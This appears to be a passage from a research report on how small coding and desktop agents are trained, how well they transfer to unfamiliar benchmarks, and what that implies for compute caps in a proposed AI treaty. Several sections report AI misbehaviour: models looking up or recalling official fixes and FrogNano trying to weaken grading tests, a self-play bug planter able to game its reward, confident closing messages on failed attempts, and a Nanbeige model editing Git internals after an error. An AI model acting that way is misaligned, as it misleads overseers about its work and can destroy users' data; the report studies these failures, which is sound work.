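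Student models came closest to surpassing their teachers when each was trained on a single project. Shen and colleagues trained a separate 32-billion-parameter model for each of three projects, using 8,000 trajectories per project and GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher. The students scored 52.2% on Django tasks, compared with the teacher's 51.2%, and 51.1% on SymPy tasks, compared with 48.9%. On Sphinx, the student scored 37.1% and the teacher 43.5%. Both student leads are small enough to be due to chance. Dettmers argues that a student has an advantage on private code, which its teacher was not trained on. Django and SymPy are well-known public projects, so they don't test that argument well.

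SERA-8B probably gained a lot from having a teacher. SkyRL-8B started from the same model, Qwen3-8B, but learned by reinforcement learning without a teacher, and it scored 9.4% against SERA-8B's 31.7%. The gap was much smaller among agents based on Qwen3-32B, where DeepSWE reached 42.2% through reinforcement learning and SERA-32B reached 49.5%. The methods differed in other ways too, but a weak model has few successes of its own to learn from, so it makes sense that a teacher would help the smaller model more.

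### Agents presented as free of teachers

By 2026, a small model could be good enough to train without imitating a larger one. Qwen3.5-4B scored 39.4% before Microsoft trained it into FrogNano. Kim and colleagues call this training free of distillation, which is accurate in the usual sense of the term. Stronger models could write tasks, but they supplied no actions, reasoning or patches for FrogNano to imitate, and no larger model graded its attempts.

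The task writer still supplied every problem, fix and hidden test. Kim and colleagues brought in a stronger one for round five, but they made the tasks harder at the same time, so the stronger writer may not have been essential. Because real GitHub tasks worked well in the first round, a developer with enough suitable ones might not need a task writer, at least early on.

The starting model is a bigger unknown, because its public documentation doesn't make clear which agent sessions, if any, Alibaba trained it on. If Karpathy's 2025 remark about small models being distilled also applies to this later model, FrogNano began as a distilled model that could already reach almost two-thirds of its final score.

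The SWE-PreTrain models were distilled from other models, since they learned by imitating those models' recorded sessions. Chai says they had no teacher, but this is true only in the sense that no other model took part while they were training.

Three public collections of such recordings came from models larger than any of Chai's. The related nanoswe project used mini-coder's 400,000 trajectories, which Qwen3-Coder-30B generated. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* contains 258,000 trajectories from Qwen3-Coder-480B. Xiang Li's *SWE-ZERO-12M-trajectories* (2026) contains 12.3 million from mini-coder 1.7B, which was itself distilled from Qwen3-Coder-30B.

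Some recordings also contain human help. SALT-NLP's *SWE-chat* (2026) has about 18,000 sessions in which real developers worked with coding agents. In 45.7% of the Claude Code turns the researchers analyzed, the user corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. A model trained on such sessions can learn from the developers as well as from the agent.

### Self-play

In self-play, a model sets its own problems and learns from solving them. This is the nearest thing to a coding agent that needs no larger model. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a single 32-billion-parameter model both to plant bugs and to fix them. Their method, SSR, starts with ordinary software projects and needs no written bug reports or instructions for running the tests:

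1. The model works out how to run a project's tests, then breaks the code by deleting parts of it or undoing an old change.
2. It deletes or weakens the tests that would expose the bug.
3. A program confirms that the bug makes tests fail and that every changed file contributes to it.
4. The same model, now acting as the repairer, sees the broken code and the missing tests and typically makes eight attempts at a fix.
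5. Some failed repairs become new bugs for it to fix.

A repair earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The reward for planting a bug depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails the program's checks;
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1;
- 1 − 1.8s in all other cases.

A bug that the model fixes once in eight attempts earns a reward of 0.775, while one that it fixes four times earns 0.1. This encourages bugs that are hard but possible to fix. In practice, a simpler reward for any valid bug worked almost as well.

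SSR raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The model also scored higher than a version trained on human-written issues and their tests. Training only on bugs saved from earlier self-play worked less well, which suggests the model benefited from planting new bugs as it improved.

The model had already learned from larger ones, though. It was an early version of Meta's Code World Model. *CWM* (2025) reports that Meta's mid-training data included 3 million trajectories from Llama3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-A22B, so only the last stage of training, self-play, was independent of larger models. The experiment also used 512 H100 chips and did not test a model with only a few billion parameters.

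Wei and colleagues give reasons to doubt that self-play can improve a model indefinitely. A chess player can win only by playing better, but a model that plants bugs can earn a high reward without teaching the model that repairs them anything useful. For example, it could write a test that fails at random, or keep hiding the same kind of bug more thoroughly. They recommend limiting self-play and basing it on varied, real code. Self-play might replace a teacher model, but it would still depend on human-written software.

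### If governments had banned large training runs

If governments had banned all training runs above 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could still have pre-trained every small model in the first table, by the estimates used here, but not GLM-4.5, which took about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Which small agents could still exist would depend mainly on when the ban began.

A ban from January 2026 would have changed little. GLM-4.6, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3.2 were already available to download, so developers could have made mini-coder and SERA-8B exactly as they did. Qwen3.5-4B and Nanbeige4.2-3B came later, but both are below the limit, and their developers could have used the existing large models. Some scores might have been lower without the newest models for teaching and writing tasks.

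A ban from January 2024 is much harder to assess. Claude 2, the best model in the original SWE-bench comparison, had resolved only 1.96% of the benchmark's tasks, so there were few successful trajectories to imitate. But not all later teachers were above the limit. Qwen3-Coder-30B would have taken about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train if Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens, as it did for Qwen3. GLM-4.5-Air, which uses about 12 billion parameters per token, would have taken about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it was trained on 23 trillion tokens, like GLM-4.5.

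| Agent | Likely loss under a ban from January 2024 | Whether developers could still have made it |
|---|---|---|
| mini-coder 4B | no direct loss | possibly, with the same teacher |
| SERA-8B | GLM-4.6 | possibly, with GLM-4.5-Air and the same score |
| FrogNano | perhaps its task writers and some of Qwen3.5-4B's data | the method could work, but the starting model might be worse |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | perhaps some of the models behind its data | probably not in the same form |
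| SWE-PreTrain | sessions from the largest agents | probably a weaker version |
| SSR | its starting model, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | only with a smaller or less trained model |

Most of these answers depend on whether developers could have built good mid-sized models without help from larger ones. FrogNano and SSR suggest that a model can improve a lot through its own attempts once it solves a fair number of tasks, but neither experiment shows how a small model could reach that point alone. My best guess is that working small agents would still have arrived without larger models, but later. These experiments can't establish how much later.

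Another possible route uses no language model. *SWE-ZERO-Free* describes an ordinary program that reads a human fix and works backward to write a plausible search and edit. The program produced 12.2 million trajectories for about $13. The trajectories contain no test results, and their reasoning comes from templates. The developers have not yet trained a model on this data, so it is unclear whether it would be a useful substitute for a teacher model's output.

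If a ban began today, the teacher models would already be public. Governments can't recall every downloaded copy of GLM-4.6, and anyone who has one can use it to generate new trajectories for new projects. Millions of finished trajectories are also public.

This stock is better for reproducing today's small agents than for improving on them. Shen and colleagues think that a teacher model's ability largely limits its students' ability, and that surpassing the teacher may require reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs suitable tasks, and David Hall of the AI organization Open Athena argues in *There is no posttraining data commons* (2026) that nobody has built a public supply of them comparable to the web text used in pre-training.

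Trajectory counts can also overstate a dataset's variety. Xiang Li's 12.3 million trajectories are 100 attempts at each of 122,908 code changes. Nobody checked the attempts with tests, and most stop before submitting a patch. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 100,000 of them raised its score from 0% to only 5.3% on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

### How to count a teacher's compute

A small agent's total compute can be written as

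C = C_S + C_G + wC_T,

where C_S is the compute for training the student, C_G is the compute for generating the teacher's examples and C_T is the compute for training the teacher. The weight w is the share of the teacher's training charged to this student.

Generating the examples hardly matters. For mini-coder, the teacher processed about 5.5 billion tokens at roughly 2 FLOP per active parameter, so

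C_G ≈ 2 × (3 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

That is less than one ten-thousandth of the compute used to pre-train the 4-billion-parameter student. The choice of w matters much more, as shown in the table, which uses the token assumptions above and assumes that GLM-4.6 took as much compute as GLM-4.5.

| Student and teacher | Teacher not counted (w = 0) | One-tenth counted (w = 0.1) | Teacher counted in full (w = 1) |
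|---|---|---|---|
| mini-coder 4B, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 8.6 × 10²³ | 9.3 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| SERA-8B, GLM-4.5-Air | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| SERA-8B, GLM-4.6 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 6.1 × 10²⁴ |

As with DistilBERT, the choice between the first and last columns depends on whether the developer already has a teacher. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students is reasonable for accounting, but each student's share changes whenever someone trains another. Counting all of the teacher's compute can also overstate the compute needed to reach a score, since SERA-8B did equally well with the teacher that required less.

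For a ban on individual training runs, the largest run matters more than the total. Training mini-coder and its teacher together took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but neither run exceeded 10²⁴. SERA-8B's history includes a run of about 4.4 × 10²⁴ if GLM-4.6 was the teacher. A complete check would also have to cover the teacher's own teachers, but the public documentation for a starting model such as Qwen3.5-4B isn't detailed enough for that.

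## Whether small agents succeed outside familiar tests

Small coding agents keep much of their skill on unfamiliar tests, but the small computer-use agents tested on new desktop tasks lost most of theirs. Outside researchers ran most of the desktop tests, while the coding scores come mainly from the agents' own developers.

### Newer desktop tests

OpenComputer has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop programs. Wei and colleagues had AI agents write the tasks and favored tasks with many steps. Grading programs check an average of 6.9 conditions per task. The table compares each model's published OSWorld-Verified score with its OpenComputer score. The last column gives the average share of conditions each model met, counting unfinished tasks.

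| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OpenComputer | Share of score kept | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 68.3% | 91% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 64.4% | 89% | 76.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 73.1% | 58.8% | 80% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 56.2% | 32.3% | 57% | 59.4% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 52.3% | 5.7% | 11% | 27.8% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | 10.9% | 24% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.8% | 7.8% | 19% | 31.7% |

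Qwen3.5-27B and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B score within four points of each other on OSWorld-Verified, but the larger model finishes almost six times as many tasks on OpenComputer. We would expect this gap if small agents' success on familiar tests doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

Specialist training may be part of the reason. GUI-Owl beats the general-purpose Qwen3.5-9B by 10.5 points on OSWorld-Verified but trails it by 2.1 on OpenComputer. EvoCUA, however, keeps most of its lead over Qwen3.5-9B, scoring 4.3 points higher on OSWorld-Verified and 3.1 higher on OpenComputer.

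Harder tasks lower every model's score, and they lower weak models' scores more. Suppose an OpenComputer task were like k OSWorld tasks in a row, so that a score of p fell to pᵏ. GPT-5.4's two scores give

k = ln 0.683 / ln 0.750 ≈ 1.33.

GUI-Owl would then score about 42% (0.523^1.33). It scored 5.7%, so extra length of this kind explains only a small part of its drop.

The harness may explain more, because the OSWorld-Verified scores come from various harnesses, while Wei and colleagues ran every model in their own harness. GUI-Owl averaged 73.6 steps per task and GPT-5.4 averaged 19.0, which suggests that the smaller agent often got stuck. Size isn't the only factor, since Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored only 16.4%.

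*MyPCBench* tests agents in another kind of unfamiliar setting, the computer of one fictional user, with years of emails, bank payments and food orders spread over 17 web apps. In its 184 tasks, an agent has to work out which records are relevant before it can use them. For example, one task is to work out whether the user can afford two trips already booked, given the credit-card balance.

*MyPCBench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 fully solved 55.4% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 29.3% and GPT-5.4 mini 19.0%. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, solved 7.6%, and Qwen3.5-9B solved 2.7% (five tasks). Every model in this main comparison had a command line. The 9-billion-parameter model's result is probably too low, because it made much more partial progress without one.

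The 35-billion-parameter model finished only 7.6% of tasks, about a quarter as many as GPT-5.5, but it came closer on the grading criteria, meeting 42.5% compared with 54.1%. On tasks that involved seven or more apps, both Qwen models and GPT-5.4 mini finished none, while GPT-5.5 finished 4.5% and Opus 36%.

### Size and training on longer desktop tasks

*OSWorld-Pro* directly tests whether more parameters help. Its 305 tasks average 9.2 subgoals, each of which depends on earlier ones. About a third of the tasks use programs that are rare in other tests, about a third need at least four programs, and the rest run on unusual versions of Linux. An AI judge, which agreed with human annotators on 94.1% of subgoals, decides whether the agent completed them all.

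| Model | All tasks | Rare programs | Four or more programs | Unusual systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 76.1% | 70.6% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, 125B | 55.1% | 66.7% | 58.7% | 32.9% |
| Kimi K3, 2.8T | 39.3% | 46.2% | 43.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 32.1% | 43.6% | 33.9% | 12.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 16.7% | 32.5% | 11.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 10.2% | 20.5% | 6.4% | 0.0% |

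Size helps within a generation, as the two Qwen 3.8 models show, although they also differ in design. But training seems to matter more. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen's score tripled from version 3.6 to 3.8, and the newer model scored nearly twice as high as the 122-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. Among closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 74.4%, almost the same as Sol, at about a twentieth of the cost per task. OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes, so the lower price only suggests that Luna is smaller.

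Every open model here does worst on unusual systems, and Qwen 3.8 27B completes about one in eight of those tasks. Sol does slightly better on them than on the other tasks. The Nvidia researchers suspect developers have little commercial reason to train on obscure versions of Linux. If so, this category comes closest to measuring what an agent can do without practice.

The agent advanced a subgoal with 80.0% of its actions, compared with 78.9% for Sol, so poor clicking doesn't explain its failures. But it completed only 54.9% of the feasible subgoals, compared with 93.1% for Sol. When each subgoal depends on the last, one that the agent can't finish blocks everything after it.

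The smallest model in that comparison has 27 billion parameters, and *OSWorld 2.0* includes no small model in its main results. Among the larger models it tested, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the 108 tasks, MiniMax M3 and Kimi 2.6 each completed 4.6%, and Qwen 3.7-Plus completed 2.8%. Success also dropped as tasks got longer, and the models that XLANG Lab compared by task length completed none of the tasks that would take a person more than 163 minutes.

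XLANG Lab attributes these failures to lost instructions, missed messages and skipped checks, more than to trouble with the mouse or with code. The models spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from or repairing mistakes. Small agents could share all these weaknesses, but these results don't show how much worse they would be.

### Coding tests beyond SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Pro tests agents on longer code repairs and additions. Its public set has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks in areas such as system administration, security and scientific computing. The table combines scores reported in *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* with Microsoft's scores for FrogNano.

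| Model | Non-embedding parameters | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Share of score kept | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3B | 63.6% | 46.9% | 74% | 44.1% |
| FrogNano | 4B | 61.5% | 37.6% | 61% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8B | 53.1% | 33.8% | 64% | 29.2% |
| Gemma4-12B | 10B | 44.2% | 21.9% | 50% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 38.8% | 29.4% | 76% | 25.8% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 4B | 14.0% | 4.0% | 29% | 12.4% |

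These models' scores don't drop as sharply on unfamiliar tests as the small desktop agents' did, and smaller models don't consistently drop more than larger ones. Gemma4-12B beats Qwen3.5-4B on SWE-bench Verified but loses to it on SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. Model family predicts how much of its score a model keeps better than parameter count does.

Nanbeige tested its own model and the Qwen and Gemma models in a different harness for each benchmark: OpenHands for SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent for SWE-bench Pro and Terminus 2 for Terminal-Bench. Microsoft ran FrogNano on all three benchmarks in one harness, Leaf. The nine-point gap between Nanbeige4.2-3B and FrogNano on SWE-bench Pro therefore reflects differences in both the models and the harnesses. Terminal-Bench also has only 89 tasks, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about five points.

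Kim and colleagues trained FrogNano mostly on Python projects and used only SWE-bench Verified to choose between versions. The other tests played no part in its training, so they are useful for checking whether its skills transfer. FrogNano gained 22.1 points on SWE-bench Verified. It beats Nanbeige's figures for its starting model, Qwen3.5-4B, by 8.2 points on SWE-bench Pro and 5.3 on Terminal-Bench, though these two gains are uncertain because the harness changed. The training seems to have taught some general skill, but much of what it taught seems to help mainly with short Python repairs.

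Kim and colleagues also tested FrogNano on PatchEval-Verified, a set of 230 real security flaws disclosed between 2015 and 2025. The agent has to repair the vulnerable project, and a program then checks whether the flaw is gone. FrogNano fixed 47.3% of the flaws. Some of the projects are in JavaScript or Go, so the result is decent evidence of skill outside its main training language.

Comparisons with large models are less controlled, because Kim and colleagues took the other models' scores from official rankings and developers' reports, which use various harnesses. Across the four coding tests, they conclude that FrogNano matches year-old models with 32 billion to more than 100 billion parameters and competes with GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Most of those models were well behind the leaders by September 2026, so the results show a small agent catching up with the previous year's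 large models.

Nanbeige4.2-3B also does well outside coding, at least in its developers' tests. On GDPval, a test of office work, it scored 74.3% in Nanbeige's own harness and 68.8% in OpenClaw, a public one. Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.9% and 38.0%. These results are fairly strong evidence that Nanbeige4.2-3B can do more than repair software. But Nanbeige trained it on many office tasks, so the results are better evidence of a wide range of trained skills than of ability on unfamiliar work.

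### Leaked answers and shortcuts

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because of leaked answers, which could make any agent look better than it is. *OpenAI Abandons SWE-bench Verified After Finding 59% of Failed Tests Were Flawed* (Moen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that gains "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark" in training. Progress on the benchmark had already slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

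The faulty tests that OpenAI found, by contrast, lower the scores of agents that solve the task honestly. An agent that has memorized the official fix can still pass, so faulty tests and leaked answers are worse together than either is alone.

An agent can also look up the answer while it works. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, looked for this in three large open models on two tests. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from public projects in nine programming languages. The other test, DeepSWE, has 113 long, original tasks (it is unrelated to Together AI's agent of the same name). Three AI judges read every attempt and looked for four kinds of shortcut:

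- downloading the project's later code or its discussion of the fix
- searching the local project history for future changes
- rewriting the official fix from memory
- other tricks, such as finding a newer copy of the code on the same machine

With ordinary instructions and internet access, the models tried a shortcut in 60.7% to 90.1% of their attempts at SWE-bench Multilingual. Ludwig and colleagues then told them to write their own solutions, and the rate fell to between 9.8% and 14.2%. The table shows how the scores changed.

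| Model | Multilingual, ordinary instructions | Multilingual, own solution | DeepSWE, ordinary instructions | DeepSWE, own solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 73.4% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 75.3% | 65.5% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 62.2% | 59.9% |

Shortcuts raised scores by 7 to 13 points on the public tasks. They also widened the gap between the best and worst models, which shrank from 9.0 points to 3.5 without them. On DeepSWE, the models tried shortcuts about as often but rarely found anything useful.

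### Whether leaks favor small models

FrogNano seems to have gained less from shortcuts than these larger models. About 3% of its attempts involved confirmed cheating. Although it had unrestricted internet access, it mostly cheated by trying to weaken the grading tests. Kim and colleagues defined cheating more narrowly than Ludwig and colleagues, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But the difference is large enough to suggest that an unsupervised comparison would favor the large models.

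Memory is less clear. Small models recall fewer obscure facts, which should make them worse at reproducing a fix they saw once or twice in training. Lack of space wouldn't stop them, though. The average human fix in the original SWE-bench changed 33 lines. At about 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, 500 such fixes come to

500 × 33 × 40 × 8 ≈ 5.3 million bits.

A 3-billion-parameter model can store up to about 6 billion bits, over a thousand times as much as the fixes require. If its training data repeated the fixes often enough, it could memorize them all. An accidental leak therefore probably helps large models more, but heavy repetition could help small ones just as much.

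Small models also face two risks of their own. A teacher model that has memorized a fix may reproduce it in the trajectories used to train the student. A developer that chooses between versions by their SWE-bench Verified scores, as Microsoft did, may pick one that suits that test in particular.

The cleanest check uses bugs reported after a model's training ended. SWE-rebench collects such bugs from GitHub every month. The January scores below come from AI-Radar, a news site, and the February scores come from AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*.

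| Model | January 2026, 48 tasks | February 2026, 57 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% |

The two months aren't comparable, partly because the February update removed an 80-step limit, according to AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results*. Within each month, each score has a standard error of about seven points.

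Qwen3-Coder-Next is the closest of these to a small model, with 3 billion active parameters but 80 billion in total. It performs about as well as MiniMax M2.5. AI Productivity's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Tops SWE-rebench at Pass@5 With Only 3B Active Parameters* reports that the Qwen model solved 64.6% of the January tasks at least once in five attempts, more than Opus 4.6 did on its own (58.3%). So a model that does little arithmetic per token can repair bugs it has never seen, though not very reliably.

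That doesn't settle the question for models with few total parameters, which can store far less knowledge. Neither Nanbeige nor Microsoft reports a SWE-rebench score. The best available substitute is the comparison with SWE-bench Pro, where small models other than the two Gemma models kept 61% to 76% of their scores. Nanbeige4.2-3B and FrogNano should have lost much more if leaks or overfitting explained most of their ability.

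### How small agents fail

In about 70% of its failed attempts at SWE-bench Verified, FrogNano never fixed the bug. Kim and colleagues sorted those attempts by cause:

| Cause | Share of attempts that never fixed the bug |
|---|---|
| Changed the wrong part of the program or treated the wrong cause | 38.8% |
| Misread the request | 31.5% |
| Misunderstood how a library or function works | 14.1% |
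| Left the fix incomplete | 13.7% |
| Missed an unusual case | 1.9% |

Only the third cause looks like missing knowledge, and it accounts for about a tenth of all failures (0.698 × 0.141). This fits the view that an agent that can read the code doesn't need to store many facts. The proportion could be higher in less famous projects, whose libraries rarely appear in a small model's training data.

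The most common mistake tends to come around the 40th step. By then the agent has interpreted the request correctly, but it edits code that passes the error along instead of the code that causes it. For example, if a web page shows the wrong date because of a bug in the code that stores dates, the agent might change only the code that displays them. The stored data would then still be wrong, even though the page looks right.

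It is also hard to tell from FrogNano's closing message whether it succeeded. In training, 65.1% of its failed attempts ended with confident language, only seven percentage points less than for successful attempts. A person supervising such an agent would have to run the tests.

A user's report on Nanbeige4.2-3B, *Amazing for its size, but spirals into questionable solutions*, describes the model taking risky steps after a first mistake. The user asked it to add a file to a project's ignore list and update a linked project. When something failed, the model began undoing earlier changes and planned to overwrite the shared copy. It then edited the internal files where Git, the version-control program, stores a project's history, which can corrupt the entire history. The user also praised the model's planning and said it didn't go beyond the questions asked. Nanbeige's developers replied that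 they would train future versions to take safer intermediate steps.

That is one user's experience, but benchmark scores don't measure this kind of risk. SWE-bench gives an agent a disposable copy of a project and grades only the patch, so an agent that fails harmlessly there might do damage on someone's computer.

Limited memory causes other failures. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* reports that a repaired version of the model completed three of ten easy file-handling tasks on a computer with 32 GB of memory. The computer ran out of memory on six of the seven failed tasks. On the other, the model wrote a long file path 21 times and reached the one-hour limit. The computer could handle only about 11,000 tokens of input, less than a tenth of what Kim and colleagues allowed FrogNano.

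The same model was poor at making several tool calls at once. It made the right call in 19 of 30 tests that needed only one, but passed only 1 of 30 that needed several calls to the same function, usually because it made one call and stopped. FrogNano has a similar weakness, partly because of its training. It made simultaneous calls fairly often after the second round of reinforcement learning but almost never after the fifth. Kim and colleagues restored this behavior with further training, which cut the average attempt from 53.5 steps to 36.6 but lowered the SWE-bench Verified score from 61.5% to 59.6%.

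### Whether the minimum is falling for harder tasks

The minimum model size for unfamiliar coding tasks of moderate length is very likely falling. If FrogNano matches year-old models with 32 billion to 100 billion parameters, the size needed for those scores fell roughly 8- to 25-fold in a year. That range includes the 24-fold fall on SWE-bench Verified over 13 months. The FrogNano estimate relies on Microsoft's own comparison across several harnesses, so it is more certain that the size is falling than how fast.

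The minimum model size is also falling for longer desktop tasks, but from a much larger starting point. On OSWorld-Pro, Qwen 3.5 needed 122 billion parameters to reach 16.7%, and Qwen 3.8 got almost twice that score with 27 billion. No model with 9 billion parameters or fewer has yet been shown to do well on such tasks. But the small agents that failed on OpenComputer were much weaker than NorthCUA-Nano, a 9-billion-parameter agent from November 2026, and none of these four desktop comparisons includes it. Testing it on them would be the best way to find out whether small computer-use agents still work only on a narrow range of tasks.

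Length itself gives a reason to expect a delay. If a task has n subgoals and an agent completes each with probability q, it finishes the task with probability

P = qⁿ.

With an average of 9.2 subgoals per task, Qwen 3.6 27B's score of 10.2% implies that it completes each subgoal about 78% of the time, and Qwen 3.8 27B's 32.1% implies about 88%. A ten-point rise in reliability per subgoal roughly tripled the score. Real subgoals vary in difficulty and aren't independent, so these rates are only rough averages.

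| Reliability per subgoal | 1 subgoal | 9 subgoals | 27 subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 78% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 88% | 88% | 32% | 3% |
| 95% | 95% | 63% | 25% |
| 98% | 98% | 83% | 58% |

Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 have an average of 27 checkpoints, so agents may need to be about 98% reliable at each to finish most of them. A small model could therefore improve steadily for years on short tasks and still score near zero on long ones, until its reliability at each step passed about 90% and its score on long tasks began to rise quickly.

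We can't yet measure the minimum model size for work that takes a person several hours, because even the largest models usually fail at it. In early 2024 the largest models also usually failed on the original OSWorld, but less than three years later NorthCUA-Nano did well on the corrected version. My guess is that small agents will also succeed on the longer tests, a year or more after large ones do.

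## What a falling minimum does to compute caps

Supporters of a compute cap want to limit training operations to a number too low for anyone to train a dangerous system. Small agents make that number harder to choose, because training several of them took no more compute than the strictest proposed cap allows. The compute needed for a given skill also keeps falling, so a cap that is low enough today may be too high in a few years.

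### The proposed limits

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley whose researchers want governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It sets these limits on each training run:

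| Training run | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned |
| Further training of a model that existed before the treaty | above 10²³ FLOP | banned |
| Any permitted run | above 10²² FLOP | needs approval and monitoring |
| Any run | below 10²² FLOP | no approval needed |

For a run that needs approval, the developer would have to show inspectors all of its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to agree in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list.

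The draft would also require any cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

The treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much compute that would take. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes the 10²⁴ FLOP limit as a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence within it using methods and data from before the treaty. The institute doesn't think today's leading models are dangerous in this sense, but as a precaution it set the limit below the compute used to train them. People could keep using existing models.

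Other proposals have higher caps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give a numerical cap. One is the 10²⁴ draft. Another would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the other two would ban it above 10²⁷ and require a license above 10²⁵.

Under the EU's AI Act and state laws such as California's, a developer that crosses a compute threshold takes on duties, including reporting serious incidents, but no current law forbids the training itself.

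### Where the small agents fall

The table compares the draft treaty's limits with the compute estimates from earlier sections. The figures for the two Qwen models assume that Alibaba trained them on 36 trillion tokens.

| Training | Estimated FLOP | Position under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-PreTrain, largest model | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | one-thirtieth of the monitoring line |
| nanoswe, largest model | 4 × 10²⁰ | one twenty-fifth of the monitoring line |
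| FrogNano, post-training only | at most 1.1 × 10²¹ | about one-ninetieth of the post-training ban |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 × 10²³ | below the cap |
| Qwen3.5-4B, FrogNano's starting model | 8.6 × 10²³ | just below the cap |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | at the cap |
| Qwen3.5-9B, NorthCUA-Nano's starting model | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | above the cap |

The estimate for Nanbeige4.2-3B could be wrong by a factor of two, so the model may be above or below the cap. This matters little in practice, because its developers could have stayed under the cap by training it on somewhat less data. All these models are far below the caps of 10²⁵ and 10²⁷. GLM-4.6, the 357-billion-parameter teacher model for SERA-8B, is also far below them if it took as much compute as its predecessor. Under these looser caps, developers could train both the small agents and many of their teachers.

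Kim and colleagues could have trained FrogNano under the draft treaty without approval, but their computer would have to be in a declared facility because its eight B200 chips have slightly more capacity than 16 H100s. A machine with six B200s would not need to be in one.

Caps at these levels therefore don't prevent working coding agents. A model trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP has scored above 60% on SWE-bench Verified. Less than three years earlier, in late 2023, even the best models could barely fix real bugs, and a regulator could reasonably have assumed that software repair needed far more compute than that.

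The caps could still serve their purpose of preventing AI that could overpower humanity. Fixing small bugs in well-known Python projects is very far from that, and the draft treaty deliberately leaves room for useful AI. The small agents are stronger evidence against using the same caps to prevent lesser harms, such as automated hacking, which require skills closer to those the agents already have.

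### How quickly a margin runs out

Suppose a skill takes C operations to train today, the cap is L, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year. The skill fits under the cap after

t = log(C/L) / log r

years. If C is 10²⁵, L is 10²⁴ and r is 3, then t is log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years. The table gives the results for 3-, 10- and 60-fold yearly falls, and for the two rates calculated earlier from pairs of coding agents.

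| Yearly fall in compute | Time until a 10²⁵ skill fits under 10²⁴ | Time until it fits under 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 4.4-fold (GLM-4.5 to Nanbeige4.2-3B) | 1.6 years | 4.7 years |
| 6.6-fold (Kimi-Dev-72B to Nanbeige4.2-3B) | 1.2 years | 3.7 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 3.0 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.7 years |

Only the ratio of C to L matters. If a superintelligence would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP has a thousandfold margin. The last column shows how long that margin would last.

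Some of the margin would disappear before a treaty took effect, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagined would take one to two years. After that delay, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what now takes 3 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the slowest rate, or 6 × 10²⁵ to 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the fastest.

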